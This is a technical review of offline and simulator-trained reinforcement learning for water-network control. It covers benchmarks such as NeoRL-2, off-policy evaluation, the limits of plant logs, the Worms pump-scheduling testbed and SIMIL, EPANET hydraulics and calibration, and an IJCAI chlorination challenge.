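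After several years of applying offline RL in practice, Gao, Tu and colleagues (2025) built the seven simulated tasks in *NeoRL-2* to make the logs harder to learn from. In most of the tasks, a single unvarying policy produced the data. In one task, the controller adjusts the inlet gate of a 100-metre water pipeline to meet a target flow at the outlet. Each adjustment affects the outlet only after a delay, and the target changes about three times per run. Another task, controlling a diabetic patient's blood glucose, also has long delays. A random policy scores 0, and a good policy trained by trial and error in the simulator scores 100.

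| Controller | Water pipeline | Blood glucose |
|---|---|---|
| Policy that produced the logs | 69.3 | 73.9 |
| Imitation | 68.6 | 75.1 |
| CQL | 81.1 | 11.0 |
| TD3+BC | 82.0 | 74.2 |
| MOPO | −26.3 | 34.6 |
| ACPO (2026) | 95.2 | 94.9 |

TD3+BC maximizes action values minus a penalty for the squared distance between its action and the logged one. It beat the logs on six of the seven tasks, though by more than 5 points on only two. CQL made a clear gain on the pipeline but collapsed on glucose, which shows how unpredictable the methods are. MOPO's average on the pipeline has a standard error of 93 over three training runs, so the same method on the same logs could produce very different controllers.

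Gao and colleagues count a score of 95 as solving a task, and none of the nine methods they tested reached it on any task. Less than a year later, ACPO did so on the pipeline. During training, ACPO strengthens the constraint that keeps the policy close to the logs when the policy's actions become too unlikely under a model of the logged behaviour, and loosens it otherwise. It scored a total of 512 over the seven tasks, compared with 449 for TD3+BC and 426 for the logs. This is good evidence that the weakness was partly in the algorithms. But the pipeline is a deliberately simple simulation, and Gao and colleagues don't claim that it is faithful to a real one. *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Plasma Control in Nuclear Fusion* (2026) gets closer to real equipment by testing policies on models fitted to records of fusion experiments.

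Results on live plants are rarer, and they usually come from projects that continued training on the plant after learning from logs. Bloor and colleagues describe a controller for the acidity of open algae ponds. It first learned to imitate a conventional controller from recorded data, then kept learning on the real ponds, with daily updates. It tracked the target better and with less control effort. A project on an industrial distillation column likewise trained on records of manual operation and then fine-tuned online. These results support logs as a starting point, but they can't show how well a policy trained on logs alone would have done.

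The largest comparison of offline methods used no plant data, but it is relevant to choosing a method for plants. In *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs*, Omi, Bae and colleagues (2026) trained 162,864 policies on 114 datasets from robotics, navigation and games. No method did best on every type of data. BCQ did best on data from scripted controllers, which are probably the closest match in the study to a plant's fixed rules, but there were only eight such datasets. CQL came last in continuous control and third on Atari games. Imitating the best-scoring episodes, which was among the methods that needed the least computation, came first on Atari.

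Training settings, such as network size and learning rate, usually affected the score more than chance differences between runs did. Omi and colleagues therefore tried about 200 settings for most pairs of method and dataset, and ran each resulting policy for 100 episodes in the simulator. If an episode were a day of pumping, tuning one method this way would take 20,000 days, or 55 years. Gao and colleagues also picked the best settings by testing in the simulator, so their scores are higher than a utility with only logs could expect.

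### Estimating a policy's score without running it

Off-policy evaluation tries to score a new policy from logs that a different policy produced. Its basic form, importance weighting, takes the rewards of the logged days and gives more weight to the days that the new policy would have been more likely to produce:

Ĵ(π) = (1/M) × Σ Gₘ × Π [ π(a | s) / π_β(a | s) ]

M is the number of logged days, Gₘ is the total reward on day m, and the product runs over all decisions made that day. If operators chose a certain pump half the time and the new policy always chooses it, that decision doubles the day's weight. If the new policy would never choose it, the whole day gets a weight of zero, since the log doesn't record what would have followed a different choice.

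Because the weights multiply, long days are a problem. Suppose the new policy always has one definite choice, and at each decision the operators would match it 90% of the time, independently of the other decisions. The chance that a whole day matches is

- for hourly choices: 0.9^24 ≈ 8%
- for choices every minute: 0.9^1440 ≈ 10^−66

With hourly choices, three years of logs would contain about 87 usable days, each with a weight of about 12.5. The logs would contain no usable days if choices were made every minute, and the estimate would be exactly zero. That is the highest possible score in the one-tank network, because every reward there is zero or negative.

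The figure for minutes is too pessimistic in one respect, because operators leave a pump running for hours and 360 identical entries may reflect a single decision. But a new policy that starts the pump one minute later than the operators did still gets a weight of zero for that day.

Fixed rules make matters worse. Bloor and colleagues point out that most industrial controllers are deterministic, meaning they always respond to the same situation in the same way. Any policy that departs from the rule gets no weight, so the logs can only reproduce the old rule's score. Human operators vary their choices, but nobody records the probability of each choice, so developers have to estimate π_β. If the true probability is 0.9 for each decision and the estimate is 0.95, the weight of a 24-decision day is wrong by a factor of about 3.7. More refined versions of the method make the policy scores less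 erratic, but they can't supply actions missing from the logs, and they all assume that the plant hasn't changed since the logs were made.

Fitted Q evaluation avoids the product of weights. It learns action values for the new policy from logged rows, with the policy's own choice in place of the maximum:

Q(s, a) ← r + γ Q(s′, π(s′))

Omi and colleagues cite an earlier experiment with 2,560 policies on ten simulated tasks, in which this method could often rank the policies without running them. However, π(s′) may be an action that the logs don't contain, and then its value is again a guess. Choosing the top-ranked policy out of hundreds also takes a maximum over uncertain estimates, which is how the overestimation arose. Gao and colleagues left off-policy evaluation out of their benchmark because they knew of no method that was stable and consistent enough. A plant without a simulator may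 have no alternative to evaluating policies from logs. Developers at the water treatment plant in Drayton Valley, Canada, had to use logs to choose their training settings.

### What plant logs leave out

Three faults are common in plant logs, and better algorithms can only partly make up for them.

When a controller follows fixed rules, its log lacks some actions at some states. The EPANET rules turn a pump on when the tank level falls below 17.1 and off when it rises above 19.1. At a level of 18, the pump is on if the tank is filling and off if it is draining, so the log contains both actions. At 17 the pump is always on, however many years the log covers. Rules that react to measurements can also make cause and effect hard to separate, as Gao and colleagues warn. If a controller opens a valve whenever the pressure drops, and this only partly restores it, the log will contain open valves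 together with low pressure. A model fitted to that log may predict that opening the valve lowers the pressure.

Benchmarks have tended to understate this problem. Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2022) objected in *NeoRL* that earlier benchmarks used data from far more exploration than a real system could safely allow. According to *Trajectory-Level Data Augmentation for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026), most benchmark logs still come from partly or fully trained RL policies, whereas many real logs come from hand-designed routines that are systematically suboptimal. Some real logs are more varied. *Safe Deployment of Offline Reinforcement Learning via Input Convex Action Correction* (2025) gives the example of chemical plants that switch from one product to another. Operators supervise these changes closely and often step in by hand, so the records contain many different responses. A water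 utility's nearest equivalent may be the days when staff ran the pumps manually during repairs.

Operators also act on information that the log doesn't contain, which causes a problem statisticians call confounding. Suppose the tank starts at the same level on 100 evenings. On 80 of them, one pump runs and the level stays the same. On the other 20, a repair crew phones to report a burst main and the operator starts a second pump. The burst alone would have lowered the level by 2 metres, but the second pump limits the drop to 1 metre. The phone call isn't in the log. In the log, the level drops by 1 metre whenever the second pump runs and stays the same when it doesn't, so a controller trained on it will learn that the second pump lowers the tank level.

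None of the remedies above would catch this mistake, because they guard against actions missing from the logs, and the second pump appears in them 20 times. The models in an ensemble would all give similar wrong estimates, and MOPO's penalty would stay small. Ten more years of the same records would only make the wrong estimate more precise. Adding the missing information, for instance from repair orders, would help, as would running the second pump on a few ordinary evenings as a planned test.

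Emergencies are scarce in the logs because operators work to prevent them. If a plant has one four-hour power cut in a year, the event fills 0.05% of that year's rows. Training that minimises the average error will barely adjust the policy for it, and giving those rows extra weight still leaves only one example. Gao and colleagues tested nine methods on a simulated running robot whose logs contain only safe behaviour, although breaking its safety limit ends the run with a large penalty. None did better than the policy that produced the logs, which scored 73.6, and one method based on a learned model averaged −422. To practise handling a power cut, a policy needs a simulator in which someone has programmed how the network behaves during one.

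## Pump scheduling in Worms: three years of logs and a simulator

Donâncio and colleagues describe a station with four pumps and two tanks in Worms, a German city whose water system supplies about 120,000 people. In 2022 they released three years of the station's operating records and a simulator so that other researchers could train controllers on either. Unlike most benchmark logs, these records come from people who were running a real utility. However, the team tested all its policies only in the simulator.

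### The operators and their records

The records have about 1.6 million rows, one per minute, with the tank level, water consumption, flow, pressure and electricity use. The published code recovers the operators' decisions by counting a pump as running whenever its power reading isn't zero. NP1 is the largest pump and NP4 is the smallest.

The operators fill the tanks and let them drain each day, relying mostly on one pump. In one year of the logs, NP2 ran 43% of the time, the other three pumps ran 8–10% each, and all four were off for the remaining 30% (Donâncio and Vercouter, 2022, *Safety through Intrinsically Motivated Imitation Learning*).

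The 3-metre reserve holds 4,800 cubic metres, or 40 litres per resident. The station has no water-quality sensors, so Donâncio and Vercouter assume that the water is fresh enough if the level drops below half the tank's capacity at some point each day. The released testbed uses a slightly easier threshold of 6 metres out of 10. Both thresholds check turnover in the tank, not the age of the water at residents' taps.

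The two published descriptions of the tanks don't match. In the testbed paper, the tanks are identical and count as a single store of 16,000 cubic metres. Donâncio and Vercouter write that the capacities differ and that they model only one tank because the level in the other stays stable. If only half of the storage fills and drains, the level rises and falls twice as fast as a 16,000-cubic-metre model predicts, and the reserve lasts half as long.

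### How the simulator computes one minute

A fixed-speed pump moves less water the higher it has to lift it, and the pump curve describes this trade-off. The system curve gives the head (pressure, expressed as a height of water) that the network requires at each flow. Its static part is mainly the height of the tank's water surface above the pump. Its dynamic part is friction, which grows with the square of the flow. The pump settles at the operating point, where the two curves cross.

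With invented numbers, for a half-full tank and flow Q in cubic metres per hour:

- pump curve: head = 70 − 0.00001 Q²
- system curve: head = 52 + 0.000008 Q²

The 52 is the 47 metres up to the tank plus 5 metres of water in it. The curves cross at a flow of 1,000 and a head of 60 metres. The simulator then updates the tank:

new level = old level + (pump flow − demand) × time / tank area

If customers draw 700 cubic metres per hour, the surplus in one minute is 5 cubic metres, which raises the level by about 3 millimetres across 1,600 square metres of tank. The simulator then works out a new system curve from the new level and the next minute's demand, and repeats the calculation. By the time the tank is full, the static part has risen to 57 metres and the same pump delivers only about 850 cubic metres per hour.

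In the real simulator, demand also changes the system curve, because heavy consumption lowers the pressure in the network. Donâncio and colleagues derived these relations from measurements at the station, so the relations are probably least reliable in conditions the operators avoided, such as a nearly empty tank.

They also explain how to add variable-speed pumps, which Worms doesn't have. A pump's flow is proportional to its speed, and its head to the square of its speed. In the example, slowing the pump by 10% reduces the 70 in the pump curve to 56.7 and cuts the flow roughly in half, to about 510, because most of the head is needed to lift the water.

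The simulator uses recorded consumption, so it only includes demand from days that actually happened, and that demand doesn't change when the policy changes the pressure. It also doesn't model the pipe network under the streets. Donâncio and Vercouter treat pressure as sufficient whenever the tank level is within its limits, which leaves out surges, burst mains and power cuts.

Another omission affects the results directly. The simulator calculates a pump's power as

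power in kW = flow × water density × g × head / 3,600,000

For 1,000 cubic metres per hour at 60 metres, this gives 164 kW delivered to the water. A motor and pump that are together 80% efficient would draw 204 kW from the grid.

The published check on the simulator compares simulated average electricity use with averages calculated from measured data. The two cover different ranges, which Donâncio and colleagues attribute to the missing efficiency. The logs contain everything needed for a stricter check, which would start from a recorded tank level, replay a day of recorded pump commands and measure how far the simulated level strays from the recorded one.

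Because the simulator leaves out efficiency, it can rank the four pumps wrongly if their efficiencies differ. Suppose a smaller pump pushes 700 cubic metres per hour into the same network. Friction is lower, so the head is 56 metres, and the simulator counts 0.152 kWh per cubic metre against 0.164 for the larger pump. But if the smaller pump is 70% efficient and the larger one 80%, the true figures are 0.218 for the smaller pump and 0.204 for the larger, which makes the larger pump the better choice. Such differences are common. Roclawski, Sterle and colleagues (2022), in *IOT.H2O*, cite an investigation of 2,500 well pumps in which about 37% ran outside their design conditions.

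### The state, the actions and the two rewards

Every minute the policy receives the tank level, the water consumption, the time of day, the month, its previous action, how long each pump has run that day, and whether the level has already dropped far enough to refresh the water. It has five actions: run NP1, NP2, NP3 or NP4, or turn everything off. The operators can also run two pumps at once when demand is exceptionally high, which the policy can't do.

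Donâncio and colleagues offer two reward functions:

- first reward: r = e^(1/(−Q/kW)) − 10 B + log(1/(P + ω))
- second reward: r = −e^(−1/kW) − 10 B + log(1/(P + ω))

Q is the flow through the running pump and kW is its power. If no pump is running, the first term drops out. B depends on the tank level. P is the time the chosen pump has already run that day, and the second reward treats time with all pumps off the same way. ω is normally 1 but rises to 30 for the minute in which the controller switches to a pump that has already run that day.

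The table gives the size of each term for one minute, assuming flow in cubic metres per hour, running time in minutes, natural logarithms and the 164 kW pump from the example.

| Situation | Contribution to the reward |
|---|---|
| Pump running, first reward | +0.85 |
| Pump running, second reward | −0.99 |
| That pump has already run for 1 hour | −4.1 |
| That pump has already run for 10 hours | −6.4 |
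| Tank at 2.5 metres | −5 |
| Tank at 2 metres or below, or full | −10 |
| Level first drops below 6 metres that day | +10, once |

Except in the first minutes of a pump's day, running time affects the rewards far more than electricity does. The choice of pump hardly changes the electricity term. Replacing the 164 kW pump with the smaller one from the example raises the first reward by 0.01 and the second by 0.003. The first reward also increases when the controller runs a pump, but the running-time penalty cancels this increase within about two minutes.

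The algorithm listing for the first reward has the exponent −Q/kW, where the printed equation has 1/(−Q/kW), and this reverses which pump is preferred. The smaller pump is more efficient, moving 6.6 cubic metres per kWh against the larger pump's 6.1. The printed equation gives the smaller pump a slightly higher value, 0.86 against 0.85, but the listing gives it a lower one, 0.0014 against 0.0022. Donâncio and Vercouter print the same equation, so the error is probably in the listing. It would have little practical effect, because the listing's values are close to zero.

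The penalty for switching is also weaker than it looks. It is 2.7 for going back to a pump that has run for one minute, 0.05 for one that has run for ten hours, and zero for one that hasn't yet run that day. The reserve is a soft limit too. At 2.8 metres the tank penalty is 2 per minute, while running a pump that has already run for ten hours lowers the first reward by about 5.5, so for a while, leaving the pumps off and using the reserve gives a higher reward.

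Donâncio and colleagues don't assume that these rewards lead to the best policy. They suggest instead setting goals copied from what the operators do, such as reaching a certain tank level by a certain time of day.

### SIMIL and the 2022 experiment

Donâncio and Vercouter had already used the logs and simulator to test a method of their own, SIMIL, short for the title of their paper. It gathers training data in the simulator but stays close to what the operators did:

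1. It looks up the k moments in the operators' records that are most similar to the current simulated one in tank level, consumption, time and month.
2. It takes the action that the operators chose most often in those moments and carries it out in the simulator.
3. It adds a bonus to the reward if the current state is a common one in the records.
4. It stores the result, and REM, the method that averages several estimates of Q, later trains on everything stored.

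The bonus is ρ η(s), where ρ is a weight and η(s) measures how crowded the records are around state s:

η(s) = (1/N) × Σ K((s − sᵢ)/h)

The sum runs over the N recorded states sᵢ. K is a bell-shaped function that is largest when s and sᵢ are equal, and h sets how close two states must be to count as neighbours. The idea is that operators avoid bad states, so bad states are rare in the logs. But good states can be rare too, so an unusually full tank the day before a heatwave would also get only a small bonus.

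SIMIL needs a simulator during training, so it isn't offline RL in the strict sense. It restricts the actions in the training data but not those of the finished policy. The similarity search also ignores which pump is already running, so the majority vote could flip from one minute to the next.

Donâncio and Vercouter compared SIMIL with plain REM and with BCQ, which only considers actions the operators were reasonably likely to take. They used one year of data for training and another for evaluation. Because training involves chance, they trained five models for each method and reward, 30 in all. To make the comparison fair, they ran the training data for all three methods through the simulator as well. A flaw in the simulator would affect both training and testing, so it wouldn't show up in the scores.

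The table gives the five models' average electricity use relative to real operation, with the standard deviation. The other columns show how the model with the highest reward divided its time.

| Controller | Electricity (%) | Off (%) | NP1 (%) | NP2 (%) | NP3 (%) | NP4 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operators | – | 30.5 | 8.3 | 43.4 | 8.3 | 9.5 |
| SIMIL with REM, first reward | −4.05 ± 1.97 | 17.1 | 0.2 | 28.5 | 5.3 | 49.0 |
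| BCQ, first reward | −3.54 ± 2.71 | 22.9 | 17.8 | 8.1 | 51.1 | 0.1 |
| REM, first reward | −1.11 ± 9.78 | 11.4 | 4.9 | 0.9 | 82.8 | 0.0 |
| SIMIL with REM, second reward | −3.33 ± 5.77 | 28.1 | 3.1 | 36.0 | 4.9 | 27.9 |
| BCQ, second reward | −1.40 ± 3.33 | 37.1 | 37.5 | 0.1 | 25.4 | 0.0 |
| REM, second reward | +4.08 ± 7.93 | 32.6 | 25.9 | 0.0 | 41.5 | 0.0 |

SIMIL has the lowest average under both rewards, but under the first reward it leads BCQ by only half a percentage point. With five models each and spreads this wide, the uncertainty in that difference is about 1.5 points, so the experiment doesn't show which is better. Under the first reward, SIMIL used clearly less simulated electricity than the operators, and BCQ probably did too. None of the three averages under the second reward is clearly different from zero. Plain REM is the least dependable, with a standard deviation of almost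 10 points, so its training runs could range from using a tenth less electricity to using a tenth more.

It's doubtful that the real pumps in Worms would use 4% less electricity under these policies. Customers use the same amount of water whichever policy runs the pumps, so over a year the policies have to pump nearly the same volume as the operators. If the experiment used the simulator as released, without pump efficiency, a policy can save electricity only by pumping against a lower head. It can do that by keeping the tank level lower, which saves about 1.7% per metre, or by running smaller pumps for longer, which reduces friction. SIMIL's best policy under the first reward moved much of the pumping from NP2 to NP4, the smallest pump. Whether that saves electricity at the real station depends on how efficient NP4 is. The operators may prefer NP2 because it is the most efficient pump, an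 advantage the simulator would leave out.

Donâncio and Vercouter call the baseline real-world statistics, but they also say that they ran all evaluation in the simulator. The operators' schedule was probably simulated too, because otherwise the missing efficiency alone would have made every policy look far more than 4% better.

The pump shares don't fit the reward very well either. The running-time term is the largest regular penalty and is meant to spread the work among the pumps, yet REM's best policy under the first reward ran NP3 for 83% of the time and never used NP4. After ten hours on NP3, switching to an unused pump would have raised the next minute's reward by about 6.4. Either REM's estimates of the action values were badly wrong, or the reward in the code differs from the printed one. SIMIL under the second reward came closest to sharing the work evenly, with half of its pumping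 on NP2, compared with 62% for the operators.

Donâncio and Vercouter conclude that their rewards lead to policies that respect the safety limits, protect the pumps and save electricity. The evidence for the first two is thin. They report that the policies generally kept the tank within its safe range, but that the worst scores came mainly from breaking the tank limits. A utility would want to know how often that happened and how low the level went, since a single night without a fire reserve matters more than an average. They report results for electricity, pump use and tank level, but not the number of switches, which is needed to judge whether the policies protect the pumps.

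The discount factor of 0.99 may have contributed to the broken limits, because with one-minute steps it gives a policy little reward for filling the tank overnight. The policy can still start a pump when the level gets low, which is enough on most days but risky when one pump can't keep up with demand.

The researchers also varied the weight of SIMIL's bonus for familiar states. A weight of 1 gave better rewards than no bonus under both reward functions. Raising it to 5 improved results slightly under the first function and worsened them under the second. Their explanation is that the second function favours lower tank levels, where pumping takes less electricity, while the most common levels in the logs are in the middle of the tank.

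### Later work and an optimiser at the same plant

Few people seem to have used the testbed. *Gym4ReaL* has a pump-control task with realistic demand profiles, but it uses the hydraulic simulator EPANET rather than the Worms model. As of June 2026, Donâncio's publication list had no later paper on pump scheduling, and no other group appears to have published results on the Worms data. So nobody has yet repeated the 2022 comparison with newer offline methods or with pump efficiency included, although the data for a much better test are public.

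The logs came from IoT.H2O, a research project on cheap sensors and open-source software for water utilities. In a blog post, TU Kaiserslautern (2021) announced plans for a virtual drinking water plant based on the plant that EWR Netz runs in Worms. The project's field equipment went to a different utility, which supplies 60,000 people in 13 small towns. According to Roclawski and colleagues, the equipment measured pressures at pumps and the level in a water tower there. They sent commands to a pump through the system only on a laboratory test rig, and they report no learned policy controlling any pump.

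An older method has come closer to use at the real station. Between 2014 and 2017, Fraunhofer ITWM, a German institute for applied mathematics, worked with EWR Netz on pump-scheduling software called H2Opt. According to the institute's *Energy Efficiency in the Water Supply Management*, the planner first builds a model of the network, then a consumption profile for the day that accounts for humidity, school days and holidays. The software proposes hourly schedules, and the planner picks one. The same article reports "significant energy savings" in Worms without giving a figure, but the institute's *Energy- and Cost-efficient Drinking Water Supply* puts the savings in the Worms test at roughly 30%.

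The 30% and SIMIL's 4% don't measure the same thing. A saving depends on the schedule it is compared with, and if the operators in the logs had already adopted H2Opt's schedules, a learned policy had less left to save. But H2Opt gets its savings by matching each pump to the conditions in which it is most efficient, and the RL policies couldn't have learned to do that from their simulator because it has no efficiency curves.

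## Water network controllers trained in hydraulic simulators

The Worms simulator models one pumping station but not the pipes under the streets. EPANET calculates the flow in every pipe and the pressure at every junction, and engineers can give it an efficiency curve for each pump. Lewis Rossman, an environmental engineer, created it in the 1990s to study how water quality changes on the way to customers, according to EPA (2020). It is now the standard program for modelling water networks, and RL researchers use it to train controllers.

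### What EPANET calculates

Given the tank levels and the demands at one moment, EPANET looks for flows and heads that satisfy two sets of equations. The first set conserves water at every junction:

flow in − flow out − demand = 0

The second set relates the flow in each pipe to the head it loses through friction. With the Hazen-Williams formula, the most common choice in the US, the loss is

h = 4.727 × L × q^1.852 / (C^1.852 × d^4.871)

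Here h is the lost head in feet, L and d are the pipe's length and diameter in feet, and q is the flow in cubic feet per second. C is higher for pipes with smoother inner walls. New cast iron has a C of 130 to 140.

Take a pipe 5,000 feet long and 1 foot wide, with C = 130, that carries 2 cubic feet per second (about 900 gallons a minute):

- resistance: 4.727 × 5,000 / 130^1.852 ≈ 2.87
- head loss: 2.87 × 2^1.852 ≈ 10.4 feet, or 4.5 psi

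In a network with loops, water can reach a junction by several routes, so EPANET has to solve the equations for all pipes together. EPANET's *Analysis Algorithms* explains that the program starts by assuming water moves at 1 foot per second in every pipe. It then computes the heads, corrects the flows and repeats until the equations balance. The solution describes the network at one moment, and EPANET uses it to update the tank levels before solving again for the next time step.

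A researcher who trains a policy has to choose how simulated customers behave when pressure is low. In the simpler mode they draw their full demand whatever the pressure, so a policy can let the pressure collapse without any loss of supply showing up. In the other mode, the share of demand that customers receive is

√[ (p − P₀) / (P_f − P₀) ]

where p is the pressure, P₀ is the pressure at which the taps run dry and P_f is the pressure needed for full supply. With P₀ = 0 and P_f = 20 psi, customers get half their water at 5 psi.

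To model water quality, EPANET moves parcels of water along each pipe at the average flow speed and lets chlorine decay on the way. It assumes streams mix completely where they meet. If 300 gallons a minute at 0.6 milligrams of chlorine per litre join 100 gallons a minute at 0.2, the mixture has 0.5. If half the chlorine decays each day, about 0.06 is left after three days. Users commonly assume that tanks are fully mixed too, which is reasonable if water enters with enough force. A policy that only topped up a tank gently could leave stale water in one part of it, and a simulation that assumes full mixing wouldn't show that.

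EPANET also keeps calculating when the network needs more flow than a pump can deliver. It extends the pump's curve, even to negative head, and issues a warning. An engineer running a single scenario would notice the warning, but training code that runs thousands of simulated days has to check for it, or the policy may learn from impossible results.

### Calibration and unusual days

The head-loss formula needs a value of C for every pipe, and C can change considerably as a pipe ages. Utilities can't inspect each pipe, so engineers calibrate the model by adjusting roughness, demands and valve settings until the simulated pressures and flows match field measurements. A model that matches measurements on ordinary days can still be badly wrong in an emergency. Suppose the pipe in the example has aged to C = 100, but the model still uses 130. The fire in the table draws 1,500 gallons a minute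 on top of the daytime flow.

| Situation | Modelled loss (feet) | Real loss (feet) | Error in pressure (psi) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Night, 0.5 cubic feet per second | 0.8 | 1.3 | 0.2 |
| Day, 2 cubic feet per second | 10.4 | 16.9 | 2.8 |
| Day with a fire, 5.3 cubic feet per second | 64 | 104 | 17 |

The error at night would be hard to tell from sensor noise, but during the fire it is almost as large as the 20 psi minimum pressure that most states require.

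Even if adjusting C makes the daytime pressures match, the extra loss could be due to a leak rather than roughness. The formula depends only on the ratio q/C, so lowering C from 130 to 100 has the same effect as 30% more flow. If the pipe is smooth and a leak further down is losing 0.6 cubic feet per second, a model with C set to 100 would predict a loss of 104 feet in the fire, when the real loss would be about 78. Engineers can't tell the two causes apart using pressure readings from normal days, but they can with a flow meter on the pipe.

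Validation means comparing the model with measurements that engineers didn't use to calibrate it. For training a controller, the most useful measurements come from days when the pumps ran differently from usual, such as during a repair or a planned test, because the policy will probably run them differently too. A good match on another ordinary week is only weak evidence that the model will be accurate under those conditions. *AI-Driven Framework for Adaptive Water Network Management with Proof-of-Concept Implementation*, a 2026 paper on water losses in Jordan, describes how data from SCADA systems let utilities calibrate and validate EPANET models continuously. This helps the model stay accurate as pipes age, but most of the new data still come from normal operation.

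Researchers can also train a policy on many slightly different versions of a network, so that it doesn't depend on one set of guesses about the network. *A Toolbox for Supporting Research on AI in Water Distribution Networks* (2024) introduces EPyT-Flow, a Python package built on EPANET that includes 11 types of uncertainty. These can alter pipe lengths, diameters, roughness and chemical reaction rates, or add noise to sensor readings. This training covers only the errors that somebody thought to include, so if a crew has left a valve shut and all the simulated versions have it open, the policy hasn't been trained for the real network.

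### Pump speeds in two benchmark networks

Hajgató, Paál and Gyires-Tóth (2020), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Real-Time Optimization of Pumps in Water Distribution Systems*, trained policies on modified versions of two standard test networks. Anytown has 22 nodes and one pumping station. D-Town has 399 nodes and five stations, for which the researchers made up the pumps' efficiency curves.

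Hajgató and colleagues set a narrower task than pump scheduling. Each test case has random demands, and the policy searches for the best pump speeds for that one moment. It receives the pressure at every node, and at each step it either raises or lowers the speed of one station by a fixed amount or waits. Three waits in a row end the search. Half of the score depends on how many nodes have acceptable pressure, and 5/16 depends on pump efficiency. The other 3/16 rewards keeping water from flowing into or out of the tanks. A utility that wants to pump at night and drain its tank by day needs that flow, and the researchers acknowledge that this part of the score is a simplification.

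The algorithm was a dueling deep Q-network, a form of Q-learning in which a neural network estimates separately how good a state is and how much each action adds. The main baseline was Nelder-Mead, an older search method that tries out settings in the simulator and moves towards the better ones. During training, the policy earned rewards for approaching Nelder-Mead's answer and a bonus for stopping at a setting that scored within 2% of it.

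The researchers trained four policies on each network and tested them on 50 new cases. On Anytown the policies reached 99% of Nelder-Mead's score, but this is an easy test because the single station has so few permitted speeds that trying all of them takes at most 11 steps. On D-Town they reached 98–99% in about 20 steps, while Nelder-Mead needed about 70 simulator runs and evolutionary methods a few hundred. When random pump settings were used as the guide instead of Nelder-Mead, the D-Town policies scored 4% higher than the guide.

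Hajgató and colleagues stress that a trained policy needs only measurements, not a simulator. But the D-Town policy needs 399 pressure readings, and few utilities have a sensor at every junction. On live pumps, each of the 20 steps in the policy's search would also change the actual pump speeds, so customers would experience every poor setting before the policy reached a good one. A utility could avoid this by running the search in a simulator and sending only the final speeds to the pumps, but it would then still need a simulator.

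### Models of ten real networks

Q-learning becomes difficult with many devices because an ordinary Q-network needs one output for every combination of their settings. Twenty valves with two settings each have 2²⁰, or more than a million, combinations. A branching Q-network has separate outputs for each valve, so it needs only 40. The 2023 paper *Leveraging Deep Reinforcement Learning for Water Distribution Systems with Large Action Spaces* uses this design to control pressure. Its system, DRL-EPANET, can choose among more than a million actions at each step, and its simulations include random pipe breaks.

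The researchers tested DRL-EPANET on hydraulic models of ten real water systems. Aigües de Barcelona runs nine of them and Hidralia, another Spanish utility, runs the tenth. In the best case, mean pressure improved by 26% over the reference solution. The policy controlled only the models, so the results depend on how well each model matches its network. Outsiders can't check that because the network data are proprietary.

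High pressure widens cracks and increases leakage, so better pressure control would be valuable. But RL researchers have paid little attention to leaks. In *Leak Management in Water Distribution Networks Through Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Javed, Wu and colleagues (2025) searched for publications on RL and water distribution networks and got 374 results for 2020 to 2024, but they found only two papers that applied deep RL to leakage.

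### Starting from historical schedules

*Hybrid Reinforcement Learning for Optimizing Pump Sustainability in Real-World Water Distribution Networks* (Patel, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) describes a controller designed around the risk of simulator errors. The team, from the software company Autodesk, warns that these errors can teach a policy misleading patterns. They worked with a utility's records from 2019 to 2023 for a network with six pump or valve stations, six reservoirs and 18 demand zones. Their simulator was a model learned from data rather than EPANET. They trained their policies with proximal policy optimization (PPO), an algorithm that adjusts a policy in small steps using its recent experience.

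The researchers compared two policies with past operation on 330 days picked at random from the records. One policy only had to keep the tanks within their limits, while the other also had to reduce electricity costs.

| Source of the pump and valve settings | Violations of tank limits | Cost compared with past operation |
|---|---|---|
| Past operation | 9,493 | – |
| Policy for limits only | 661 | 1.1% higher |
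| Policy for limits and cost | 1,192 | 0.2% lower |

The drop in violations is hard to interpret. Patel and colleagues explain that their simulator can show violations even when it replays recorded settings, because its errors add up over the day. If they simulated past operation, some of the 9,493 violations may never have happened. If they counted violations in the measured levels, they compared a real network with a simulated one.

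The cost saving is tiny and depends on how much of the network the simulator includes. *Revolutionizing Water Management*, a company blog post by Patel, Zhou and colleagues (2023), labels the network as Anglian and also describes a version that merges all its reservoirs into a single tank. In that version, the policy cut costs by about 4.5% over the simulated year 2020. A single tank can store cheap water for the whole network, without the risk that any one of six separate tanks runs low or overflows.

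The policies also changed the settings up to 96 times a day. When the researchers allowed changes only every two hours, violations in another 40 cases rose from 239 to 471, and the cost saving fell from 0.56% to 0.25%. Past operation had 1,185 violations in those cases.

To make the recommendations safer, the team combined the policy with schedules that operators had used in the past. The hybrid system finds the past moment with the most similar tank levels and forecast demand, and proposes the schedule used then. If the simulator predicts that this schedule will break a tank limit, the RL policy takes over for part of the day. The researchers measured how far tank levels went outside their limits, summed over time, both while the policy was in control and afterwards.

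| When the policy takes over | Reduction while in charge (%) | Reduction afterwards (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Hours 0–2, whatever the forecast | 12.5 | 9.4 |
| Hours 12–14, whatever the forecast | 16.5 | 13.1 |
| During the predicted violation | 22.4 | 12.8 |
| Same start, with the best end time | 23.1 | 14.8 |
| Earlier start, with the best end time | 29.4 | 10.2 |

Starting early helped at first but did harm later. In the 330-day test, where the policy ran the whole day, it reduced the same measure by 88%. The cases differ, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable, but staying close to past operation apparently gives up much of the simulated gain. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much of the 88% reduction would carry over to the real network, and Patel and colleagues report no live trial that tested this.

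### Chlorine and the temptation to do nothing

In 2025 the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI) hosted a competition to explore whether AI, and RL in particular, could improve chlorination when wastewater contaminates a water network (IJCAI, *Competitions and Challenges*, 2025). According to WaterFutures' *1st AI for Drinking Water Chlorination Challenge @ IJCAI-2025*, each controller set the chlorine injection at five points of a simulated network, using 17 chlorine sensors and two flow sensors. Teams could train on ten six-day scenarios and one year-long scenario. The organisers then tested the submitted policies on a secret year-long scenario with different demands, organic matter and contamination events.

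Five teams submitted a policy. Lower scores are better in every column.

| Team | Chlorine used | Violations of chlorine limits | Infection risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31.0 million | 0.103 | 6.66 |
| 3 | 19.1 million | 0.150 | 8.07 |
| 5 | 0.2 million | 0.171 | 9.08 |
| 2 and 4 | 0 | 0.171 | 9.09 |

Two of the five policies injected no chlorine, and another injected so little that it made almost no difference. Team 1 reduced the infection risk by 27% compared with doing nothing. The entries ranged from fixed rules to deep RL, so the table isn't a ranking of RL algorithms.

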